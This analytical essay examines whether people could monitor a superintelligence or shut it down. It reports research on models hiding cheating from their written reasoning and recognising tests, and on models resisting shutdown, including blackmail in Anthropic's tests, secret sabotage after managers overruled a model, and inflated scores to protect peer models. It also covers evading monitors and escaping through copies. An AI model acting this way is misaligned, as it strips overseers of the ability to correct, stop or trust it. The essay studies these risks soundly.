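They work worst when people can't evaluate the result. Suppose a superintelligence proposes a new trading strategy, or a change to the code that will train its successor. It has permission to make the proposal, and any harm would come from the proposal's content. Like Alice, a checker that doesn't understand the content can only approve the proposal on trust or reject it.

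If only another superintelligence can follow the proposal, the operators could use one to check it, but they would need to know that the checker is aligned, which they couldn't establish about the first system. A copy of the first model would share its flaw. A model from another developer is less likely to share it, but developers train on much the same text with much the same methods, so the two models may still tend to make the same mistakes.

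How serious this is depends on how much weaker the checker is than the model it checks. If abilities rise in small steps, operators can check each model with a slightly weaker one that they have studied for months. If a developer builds a model far more capable than its best trusted one, the trusted model may be unable to interpret most of what it checks. Supporters of the argument usually expect such a jump, but neither the definition of superintelligence nor the other premises require one, so premise 4 is harder to defend if progress is gradual.

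### Reading its written reasoning

Even a weak checker can do much better if the stronger system shows its working. Developers train leading models to reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. On a hard problem, the model uses it to write down intermediate results that it will need later. This makes the text better evidence than an explanation given afterward, because if a model can carry out a plan only by writing it down, the plan has to appear in the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

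People have drawn opposite lessons from the breach at Hugging Face in July 2026. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post, describes a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany said the breach had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry replies by citing OpenAI's own report, which says that the company's current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got in, had it been running at the time.

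Henry is right that a method nobody was using can't have failed. But OpenAI, whose own security broke down, made the estimate with hindsight. The case is evidence against premise 4 if the premise is about what monitoring can do, and some evidence for it if the premise predicts what companies will do. Similarly, AISI committed to monitoring its tests in real time only after its own agents had acted against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

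Operators who read a model's written reasoning can still miss bad behavior, because the reasoning can be incomplete. In UK AISI's tests for cheating, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Operators most need to monitor reasoning in those cases, because in others the system's actions reveal the problem.

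Models are also becoming harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models at the time struggled to control the content of their written reasoning, even when they knew about the monitoring, and judged that such control was unlikely to be a major risk yet. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make leading models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

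One of those properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best that AISI had measured before was about six minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning internally has less need to write down anything a monitor could read. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

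*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. A developer could presumably favor designs that have to reason in readable text, and accept a slower or less capable model in return. Competition would discourage this, as Vinge feared.

### Reading its internal activity

To produce each token, a model computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. Whoever runs the model can record these numbers, so a cloud provider can inspect them even when the model writes nothing down. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside models.

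One simple tool is a probe. Researchers collect activations from cases where they already know the answer, such as honest and dishonest replies, and fit a formula to distinguish the two groups. They then apply it to new cases. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team called probes a "really boring technique" that nonetheless works.

Other tools try to translate the numbers into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained at Anthropic. An autoencoder is a program that learns to compress data and rebuild the original from the compressed form, which here is a description in plain language. If the program can rebuild the activations well, the description must have captured much of what was in them, though any particular sentence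 could still be wrong.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic uses monitors based on interpretability tools in production but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. His team had moved away from trying to explain a model's workings completely and toward applications that could be useful sooner. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Smith and colleagues. Operators will therefore probably have only a partial view of what a model is thinking for some time.

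The investigators in the Hugging Face case didn't have even a partial view. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own writing. Henry notes that METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the word "activation", and that the investigators couldn't question the main model involved.

These tools also provide stronger evidence of misalignment than of its absence. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Researchers can confirm a positive finding by other means, but a probe can find only what they thought to look for, so a negative result may mean they looked for the wrong thing.

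Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, goes further. He doesn't expect current lines of research to produce a highly reliable way of monitoring a superintelligence, by interpretability or any other method, and he recommends treating interpretability as one layer of defense among several. This comes close to granting premise 4, which is only that people can't monitor such a system *reliably*. There could still be a decent chance of catching the system. If actions, written reasoning and internal activity each revealed a plan 80 percent of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. With today's models, the failures may be close enough to independent for each layer to improve the chance of detection. But a superintelligence's attempt to stay hidden would be a common cause of failure in all three.

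### When a model suspects a test

Before a model has customers, developers judge it mainly by tests. Good behavior in a thousand staged situations predicts good behavior in real ones only if the model acts the same way in both. A misaligned model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to act differently.

OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI reports in *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网.

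Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. A hypothetical misaligned model does something harmful in 1 percent of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it takes all 1,000 tests to be real, its chance of passing every one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, so a clean record nearly rules out a model of this kind. If it recognizes 960 of the tests, it can fail only the other 40, and its chance of passing them all is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. A developer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the model was of this kind would still put the chance at 40 percent after 1,000 clean tests.

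The example is more extreme than the evidence on current models. A model that considers whether it might be in a test may not have concluded that it is, or changed its behavior. A well-meaning model would also notice a clumsy test, just as an honest employee notices a mystery shopper. Awareness of testing is therefore poor evidence of misalignment, but it makes good test results less convincing as a sign that the model is aligned.

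Developers can make their tests of a model more realistic, and they can also examine its activations. During the audit before Claude Opus 4.6's release, Anthropic used its method for translating activations into text and found unstated suspicions that the model was being tested. Reading activations has an advantage over staged temptations because it doesn't depend on the model being unaware of it.

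A model's suspicion that it is being tested can even help the operators. Drivers slow down for speed cameras that may be empty, and a model that could never rule out a test might behave well everywhere for as long as it stayed unsure. But Byrnes expects a capable system to recognize when it is being tested, and some situations are very hard to stage. A developer can fake a company's mailbox fairly well, but control of a country's power grid is much harder to fake.

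Monitoring a model in actual use avoids the problem of staging, so developers need it more when they can learn less from tests. They moved quickly to tighten containment after the incidents of summer 2026. But Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. Outsiders have had little way of knowing how much monitoring the companies do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a public measure of how well developers oversee their agents' actions. It also gave Anthropic's own figures, which the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor.

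## Would it resist being shut down?

Premise 5 is that people cannot shut the system down in time. That depends partly on whether the system would try to stop them. Most software wouldn't. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that doesn't know people can switch it off and couldn't stop them, so its goals make no difference to whether they can shut it down. Goals start to matter once a system knows about its off switch and has ways of interfering with it, as an agent with internet access and a customer's passwords might.

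### The coffee robot

The usual reason for expecting resistance is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favor the same intermediate ones. Stephen Omohundro made a version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave the best-known statement in 2012. He wrote that certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is an obvious candidate, and it would give a system a reason to avoid being shut down.

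The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this with a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If the machine is intelligent enough, it understands that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the off switch even if it doesn't fear death. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He thinks the same is true of curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

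### Would survival serve all of its goals?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that survival would help with most goals, but denies that agents will therefore pursue it no matter what else they must give up. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he observes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, a coffee robot that cared about its owner's wishes would sacrifice something it valued by disabling its off switch.

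A second paper, Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), adds that the case for extinction requires agents that would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, not just agents that sometimes resist it. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, including any goal that involves people being well or getting what they want. To carry on regardless, an agent would have to place no value on such things, or value something else enough to outweigh them.

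Supporters of the argument can't assume that premise 2 already supplies an agent like this, because misalignment can be very mild. Thorstad points out that a system which valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, and nobody thinks it would resist being shut down. So supporters can't use a loose definition of misalignment to make premise 2 likely and then a strict one to make premise 5 likely. If premise 5 requires near-total indifference to people, premise 2 must require it too, which makes premise 2 harder to defend.

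Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme indifference. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gave every living person tumors to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused at once and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a request. It is poor evidence about what a model would do with real power, because Byrnes's ruthless superintelligence would give the same answer.

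### Thornley's theorem

Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, thinks it may be too hard to create an agent that always does what people want, so he has a narrower goal. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He calls designing such an agent the shutdown problem, after a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues.

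In his simplest setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose that staying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. Trying to prevent a press cuts that chance to 10 percent, and trying to get someone to press the button raises it to 90 percent.

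| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Try to prevent pressing | 10% | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Try to cause pressing | 90% | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

The agent gains 4 by interfering, so it interferes. If shutdown were worth more to it than staying on, it would try to get someone to press the button instead.

Thornley's first theorem shows that this doesn't depend on the agent calculating expected values, or on any particular numbers. It covers every agent that meets six conditions:

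- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead about what each action would lead to.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.
- It doesn't mind when probability moves between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
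- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

Any such agent that prefers staying on will reliably try to prevent shutdown, and any that prefers shutdown will reliably try to cause it. The proof follows the table. The agent doesn't care whether it interferes, except as a way to affect the outcome. Its three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each outcome, and it picks the one most likely to produce the outcome it prefers.

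The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, but Thornley's second theorem shows that such an agent is hard to design. He imagines an agent that discovers facts, and prefers more facts to fewer whether its run is short or long. With zero to five facts in each run, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes (a condition called completeness), it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. For example, if it is neutral between three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer four facts in the short run to two in the long one. So it will usually care whether its run ends early.

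Interfering with shutdown normally takes time and effort, which might deter an agent. Thornley's third theorem shows that patience weakens this deterrent. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. If it expected to be shut down before that step, it would also give up 50 facts to stay on and find the 101. A more patient agent would give up even more facts to avoid shutdown.

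### Could training make it dislike interfering?

The obvious way to avoid the first theorem's result is to train the agent to dislike interference itself, but the dislike would have to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by interfering. In the worked case, a dislike worth more than 4 would be enough. If the agent later found an opportunity that made staying on worth 1,000, it would gain 400 by interfering, and a dislike worth 5 would no longer stop it. Developers can't measure such dislikes well enough to know how large a gain they would outweigh.

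Thornley also worries that an agent trained not to resist shutdown would learn too narrow a lesson. If developers rewarded it for not blocking someone's way to the shutdown button, it might learn only not to block the way. It could still talk people out of pressing the button, or hide anything that would make them want to press it. Developers could train against each of these tactics in turn without knowing whether the agent had learned not to resist shutdown in general or only to avoid those tactics. The difficulty is real, but it shows only that such training can't guarantee safety. Thornley himself says the training could be part of a solution.

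### What if someone asks it to stop?

Thorstad replies to the theorem with a story about his dog. When the dog picks up something disgusting, he would rather eat it than not, but he drops it if Thorstad tells him to. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has asked him to stop. Thorstad thinks that Thornley's setting leaves out such requests, and that adding one changes the result in two ways.

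An agent that cares about human preferences would object to defying an order, so it would no longer be indifferent to interference. The request also gives it information. People who urgently want to stop an agent may have seen a danger that it missed. Suppose that the agent in the worked case cares about people and counts a catastrophe as −1,000. The request convinces it that carrying on has a 2 percent chance of causing one. Staying on is then worth

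0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−1,000) = −10.2,

which is worse than shutdown. Any chance above about 1 percent would be enough to change its mind.

For an agent that doesn't care about people, the same request has the opposite effect. The agent learns that someone is about to press the button, but nothing that makes the results of carrying on look worse. If the chance of shutdown rises from 50 to 95 percent, the value of leaving the button alone falls from 5 to 0.5. Interfering is still worth 9 if it cuts the chance to 10 percent as before, so the agent's gain from interfering more than doubles, from 4 to 8.5.

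Thorstad's reply therefore works against anyone who presents the theorem as a proof that capable agents in general would resist. It doesn't help much if the system is largely indifferent to people, as premise 2 assumes. Thorstad would say that supporters need to argue for this indifference. He writes that his dog doesn't always obey but "will not eat me", and he would say that failing to align an agent fully is likewise very different from creating one that would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

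Even an agent that means well might also resist being shut down. A request to stop tells it something only if it thinks people may know something it doesn't, and a superintelligence might usually think it knew better. Researchers have studied this with the off-switch game, in which an AI that is unsure what a person wants can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. In the original version, its uncertainty gives it a reason to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers an AI and a person who each have private information. Even under idealized assumptions, giving either of them more information can make the AI wait less or more. An AI might therefore carry on when people whose interests it shares want it to stop, though this is much less dangerous than the misaligned superintelligence in the argument.

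### Would training teach it to accept shutdown?

The other formal argument Thorstad examines concerns situations that never came up in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) builds on earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which aim to show that most possible goals give an agent reason to keep its options open, all of which shutdown would close.

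Krakovna and Kramar suppose that training gives an agent a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world. Many functions would lead to perfect behavior in training but assign different numbers to states the agent has never encountered. According to Thorstad, Krakovna and Kramar treat all of these functions as equally likely to be the one the agent learns.

Suppose the agent is now in a new situation where it can shut down or move to another unfamiliar state that it can keep returning to. One reward function might give 5 to being off and 3 to the other state. The agent collects the reward for being off once, but it collects the other reward repeatedly. If it cares so little about the future that the repeats add only half the value of the first visit, staying on is worth 4.5 and shutting down is worth 5, so shutting down is better. If the two rewards are swapped,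 staying on is worth 7.5 and shutting down is worth 3.

The second function fits the training just as well, because neither state came up in it. So every function that favors shutdown has a counterpart that favors staying on. If there are nine states to return to, it has nine such counterparts, and the chance of learning a function that favors shutdown is at most one in ten. That chance approaches zero as the number of states grows.

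Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the functions are equally likely. If you came across an unattended albino snake for the first time, you probably wouldn't steal it, because you have learned about theft in general. The number of other things you could do with a snake would hardly affect this. Language models also learn general concepts, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

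He is right that equal likelihood is implausible for such models. But a model can generalize the wrong lesson from its training. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks far more often than for abandoning them when told to, so a model might apply "finish the task" to a shutdown request as easily as "do what people ask". Thorstad accepts that giving models more experience of shutdown requests in training could improve safety. Experiments are needed to find out which lesson a model has learned.

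### Blackmail and unfinished math problems

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, one of its experiments attracted a lot of attention. Researchers gave the model access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4, the model most prone to blackmail, did this in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's figures in skybrian's *Teaching Claude why*.

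The researchers had designed the situation to tempt the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who later said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported no sign of such behavior in real use. It also reported that the model misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test, which makes the blackmail harder to dismiss as role-play.

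Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on this test, but those scores are weaker evidence than they look. When Haiku 4.5 came out, the company declined to publish full results because the model had shown many clear signs of recognizing the scenarios as tests. Willison quotes the company as saying it didn't trust the results to be representative of real extreme situations.

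Anthropic's training method is more encouraging. Its researchers settled on training examples quite unlike the test. In these examples a user, not the model, could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or undermining oversight. If the improvement is real, the training generalized from one kind of situation to another, which Thorstad expects and Krakovna and Kramar's assumption rules out.

Thorstad calls an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

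Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent only when they said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction."

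In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind also told three leading models exactly how to comply, and resistance disappeared. It stayed at zero when they added that someone was about to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one, a threat that should have led a model to resist if it valued its own survival.

Thorstad concludes that the study gives little support to fears of catastrophe, because nothing harmful was at stake, it was one study of one task, and one model accounted for most of the resistance. The last point holds only for the runs with clearer instructions. Without them, three models resisted shutdown about nine times in ten. He also finds the original result unsurprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think that shutdown mattered more.

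This explains the behavior well, but it doesn't count against instrumental convergence. The coffee robot has no survival drive either, and disables its switch only because being switched off would stop it from delivering the coffee. Models that kept working to finish some math problems behaved much as Russell predicted. Encouragingly, people could override the tendency with a one-sentence instruction. That works as long as a model's strongest aim is to follow instructions, but under premise 2 the superintelligence has a different strongest aim.

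### Newer results

The models in those experiments date from 2025. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) reported tests of ten models on seven routine office tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as moving another team's budget without permission or tampering with a scheduled shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases.

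The rate of rule-breaking rose by 15.7 percentage points when the approved procedure could not finish the task. Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern fits instrumental convergence, because the models broke the rules mainly when that was the only way to reach the goal. Even then, most runs contained no rule-breaking.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger experiment in October. They took records of agents working on programming tasks, inserted an order to stop, and observed what the model did next. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models. An agent could check a digital signature to find out whether an order really came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers' sessions.

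The results for the 3.6 percent set show how much the signature matters. In a separate trial without signatures, the researchers also hid false stop orders in files that the agents read while working. The correct response to these false orders was to keep working.

| Model | Ignored a real order, signature available | Ignored a real order, no signature | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
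| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned shutdown orders and none of the signed ones, so some apparent resistance may be a sensible refusal to follow orders that could have come from anyone. An agent that stopped whenever it read the word "stop" would be easy to sabotage. But doubt about who sent the order doesn't explain every refusal. In the recordings of developers' sessions, about 61 percent of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. One Kimi model delayed a shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. When told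 to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, a Kimi model wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

These tests are also fairly lifelike. Other AI models, asked whether they were looking at a test, gave an average probability of 79 percent for the developers' sessions and 81 percent for records of real use.

If a cloud provider told 8.6 million instances to stop and 0.3 percent ignored the instruction, about 26,000 would keep working. But the provider can also stop the machines they run on, which doesn't require the instances' cooperation.

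Biyani and colleagues name two limits that matter more for premise 5. They tested whether agents obey an order to stop, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving that order would have scored perfectly. They also tested only agents pursuing tasks people gave them, and agents with misaligned goals of their own might resist more.

When thousands of copies of a model run in the cloud and pursue the same outcome, any one copy has little reason to resist being stopped, because the others will carry on. It has far more reason to resist the withdrawal of the whole model. A test that stops one copy at a time would therefore miss the resistance that matters most, and a patient misaligned system could pass it without jeopardizing its goal.

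Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes experiments in which models also tried, often without any explicit incentive, to keep other models from being shut down, for instance by inflating those models' test scores. Such behavior would be a serious weakness for a provider that used one model to monitor another.

Shutdown is only one kind of correction, and Soares and colleagues also wanted agents to tolerate people altering them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove some of another model's capacity for introspection. Its managers overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly sabotaged the experiment, and in eight more it interfered openly. Ten of the other eleven models never sabotaged it secretly, although many interfered openly.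 The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates can't predict ordinary behavior. But the same Gemini model ignored only 1.1 percent of signed orders to stop, which suggests that obedience to a stop order is a poor guide to how a model treats other attempts at control.

### Designs that accept shutdown

Several researchers have tried to design agents that would have no reason to resist being shut down. Such designs could matter even if alignment fails, because a developer that can't give a system good goals might still manage to give it this one property.

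*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a game between a person and an AI that is trying to assist them. The aim is to make blocking shutdown always the worse choice for the AI when the person wants it off. A non-Archimedean utility is a scale on which some things matter more than any amount of others. On such a scale, an aversion to interference would hold no matter how valuable staying on became, which would remove Thornley's worry about the aversion's strength. Developers would still have to train the AI to recognize every form of interference.

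A developer could also make an agent impatient, so that it cares little about what it could achieve later by avoiding shutdown. Thornley thinks this is promising, but any impatience makes an agent less useful for long projects.

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. His agent would have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer five facts to four whether the run was short or long, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. In the worked case, it would therefore gain nothing by changing the chance of shutdown.

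Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They measured how neutral each agent was about the length *l* of its run with the formula

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) × log₂ Pr(*l*).

When a run can be one of two lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. A separate usefulness score compares the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

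Thorstad argues that this definition of usefulness hides a large loss, which he calls a safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent delays shutdown and collects 100, while a neutral agent chooses between the runs at random and collects 50.5 on average. Both count as perfectly useful because each collects as many coins as it can in a run of that length. The neutral agent's average loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, although with only two possible lengths it is never more than half of what the ordinary agent collects.

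Thorstad is right about the agents on the grid, but a cloud customer could avoid much of the loss by deciding how long each job should run. That would be harder with an agent meant to run a company for years, which might have to keep paying for its own servers. Thorstad mainly argues that nobody should accept the loss before finding out how likely dangerous resistance is. Thornley could reply that by the time anyone was sure, it might be too late to retrain the system.

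Conitzer explores the stranger idea of making shutdown the AI's main goal, which Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have also discussed. The AI would help people only as a second choice, or because they promised to switch it off afterward. Conitzer imagines two barriers, one inside the other, with an off switch between them. The inner barrier is just strong enough to hold an AI that isn't dangerous. If an AI becomes capable enough to get through, it reaches the switch and turns itself off. In one version, the switch is a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, so an AI that gained free access to the internet would go straight there.

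Conitzer acknowledges that this could go wrong in several ways. The AI might shut itself down destructively, or first build other AIs to make sure it stayed off. Its developer might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier, until the AI was dangerous and still couldn't reach the switch. If the barrier held for years, people might come to depend on the system for their survival, and the AI might then reach the switch and turn itself off.

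## Could people shut it down if it resisted?

Many people's first objection is that an AI needs electricity, so somebody can unplug it, and this objection is a serious one. A superintelligence in the cloud would need chips, power and cooling, mostly in large buildings with known addresses, and at first people would control all of them. AI agents sometimes ignore an order to stop, but cutting the power doesn't require their cooperation. Premise 5 is true only if something keeps people from cutting the power, or delays them until doing so no longer helps.

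### Who could stop it

| Who | What they can stop | What might keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Customers' access, and every copy on machines it operates | Copies that other companies host, until those companies act too |
| The cloud company | Every job on its own machines | Copies in other companies' data centers |
| The electricity company | Power to a building or a region | Data centers with their own generators, and other regions |
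| The government | Any of the above within its borders, and network connections | Copies abroad |

A complete shutdown may need several cloud companies to act together. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Anthropic offers its Claude Fable 5 model on its own platforms and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cutting grid power would not be enough by itself, because data centers keep batteries and generators for power failures. Someone would have to go inside and switch off the machines, or get the cloud company to do it.

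For a shutdown to succeed, three conditions must hold:

- Someone notices the danger while there is still time to act.
- Every copy runs on machines that people know about and can reach.
- The people in charge believe that stopping the system costs less than letting it run.

A system that resisted shutdown could work against all three by hiding its intentions, copying itself elsewhere and making people depend on it. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond similarly to the objection that people could just unplug the AI. They write that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue, and that an escaped AI might find refuge in a rogue state's data center or run smaller, more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers.

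### What happened when companies withdrew models

Companies have quickly turned off AI models that brought in revenue. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 covering Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. They were already off when Fortune published Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) at 12:25 the next morning, so it took about seven hours at most to withdraw a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Amazon's cloud division also revoked access in all its regions, according to AI Catalog's *Anthropic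 disables Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 globally*.

Anthropic did this while disputing the reasons for the order, and in the same month it filed confidentially to go public. Officials had first asked it to pause the release, and it hadn't, according to an administration official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The episode is good evidence that a company will obey a legal order even when obeying seriously harms its business, and some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that it won't stop voluntarily.

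Access returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

Customers can make it harder for a company to retire a model, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model flatter people excessively, and few users objected. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o itself with GPT-5 in August, many users who had grown attached to the old model protested. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers and didn't remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026. This happened without GPT-4o having a plan to survive, and a system that did have one could deliberately cultivate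 the same attachment among people with more influence than the average ChatGPT subscriber.

These withdrawals show that models can be withdrawn, but not what would happen if one resisted, because none of them tried to prevent its own withdrawal. The June order also stopped short of a shutdown. It restricted who could use the models and left Anthropic's American staff free to run them. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way for users to get around a model's safeguards, and nothing the models were doing required it to hurry. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available throughout.

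### When stopping costs too much

A shutdown becomes harder to order as people come to depend on a system. Suppose officials think there is a probability *p* that it is dangerous, that letting a dangerous system run would do harm *L*, and that shutting it down would cost *C*. If they weigh these as an insurer would, they should stop it when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

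If a shutdown would cost $10 billion and the harm it prevented would cost $10 trillion (both figures are invented), a 0.1 percent chance that the system is dangerous is enough to justify stopping it. If banks, hospitals and power companies have since begun to rely on the system, the shutdown might cost $1 trillion, and officials would need to put the chance of danger at 10 percent. A misaligned system could therefore protect itself by doing excellent work and giving nobody a reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

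If *L* is human extinction, even a tiny probability of it justifies a very damaging shutdown. But many officials will not believe extinction is possible and will use a much smaller *L*. They will also remember earlier false alarms, each of which did *C* in damage and prevented nothing. The companies and patients harmed by a shutdown will know it and can complain the same day, whereas the people it might save won't know they were in danger.

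Dependence can lead to a loss of control even if the AI never resists. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls such cases accidental. His examples include people who rely on AI for so long that they lose the skills to live without it, or who can't agree to switch it off. A hospital that uses a model to manage its drug orders can go back to paper this year, but in ten years there may be nobody left who knows how the paper system worked.

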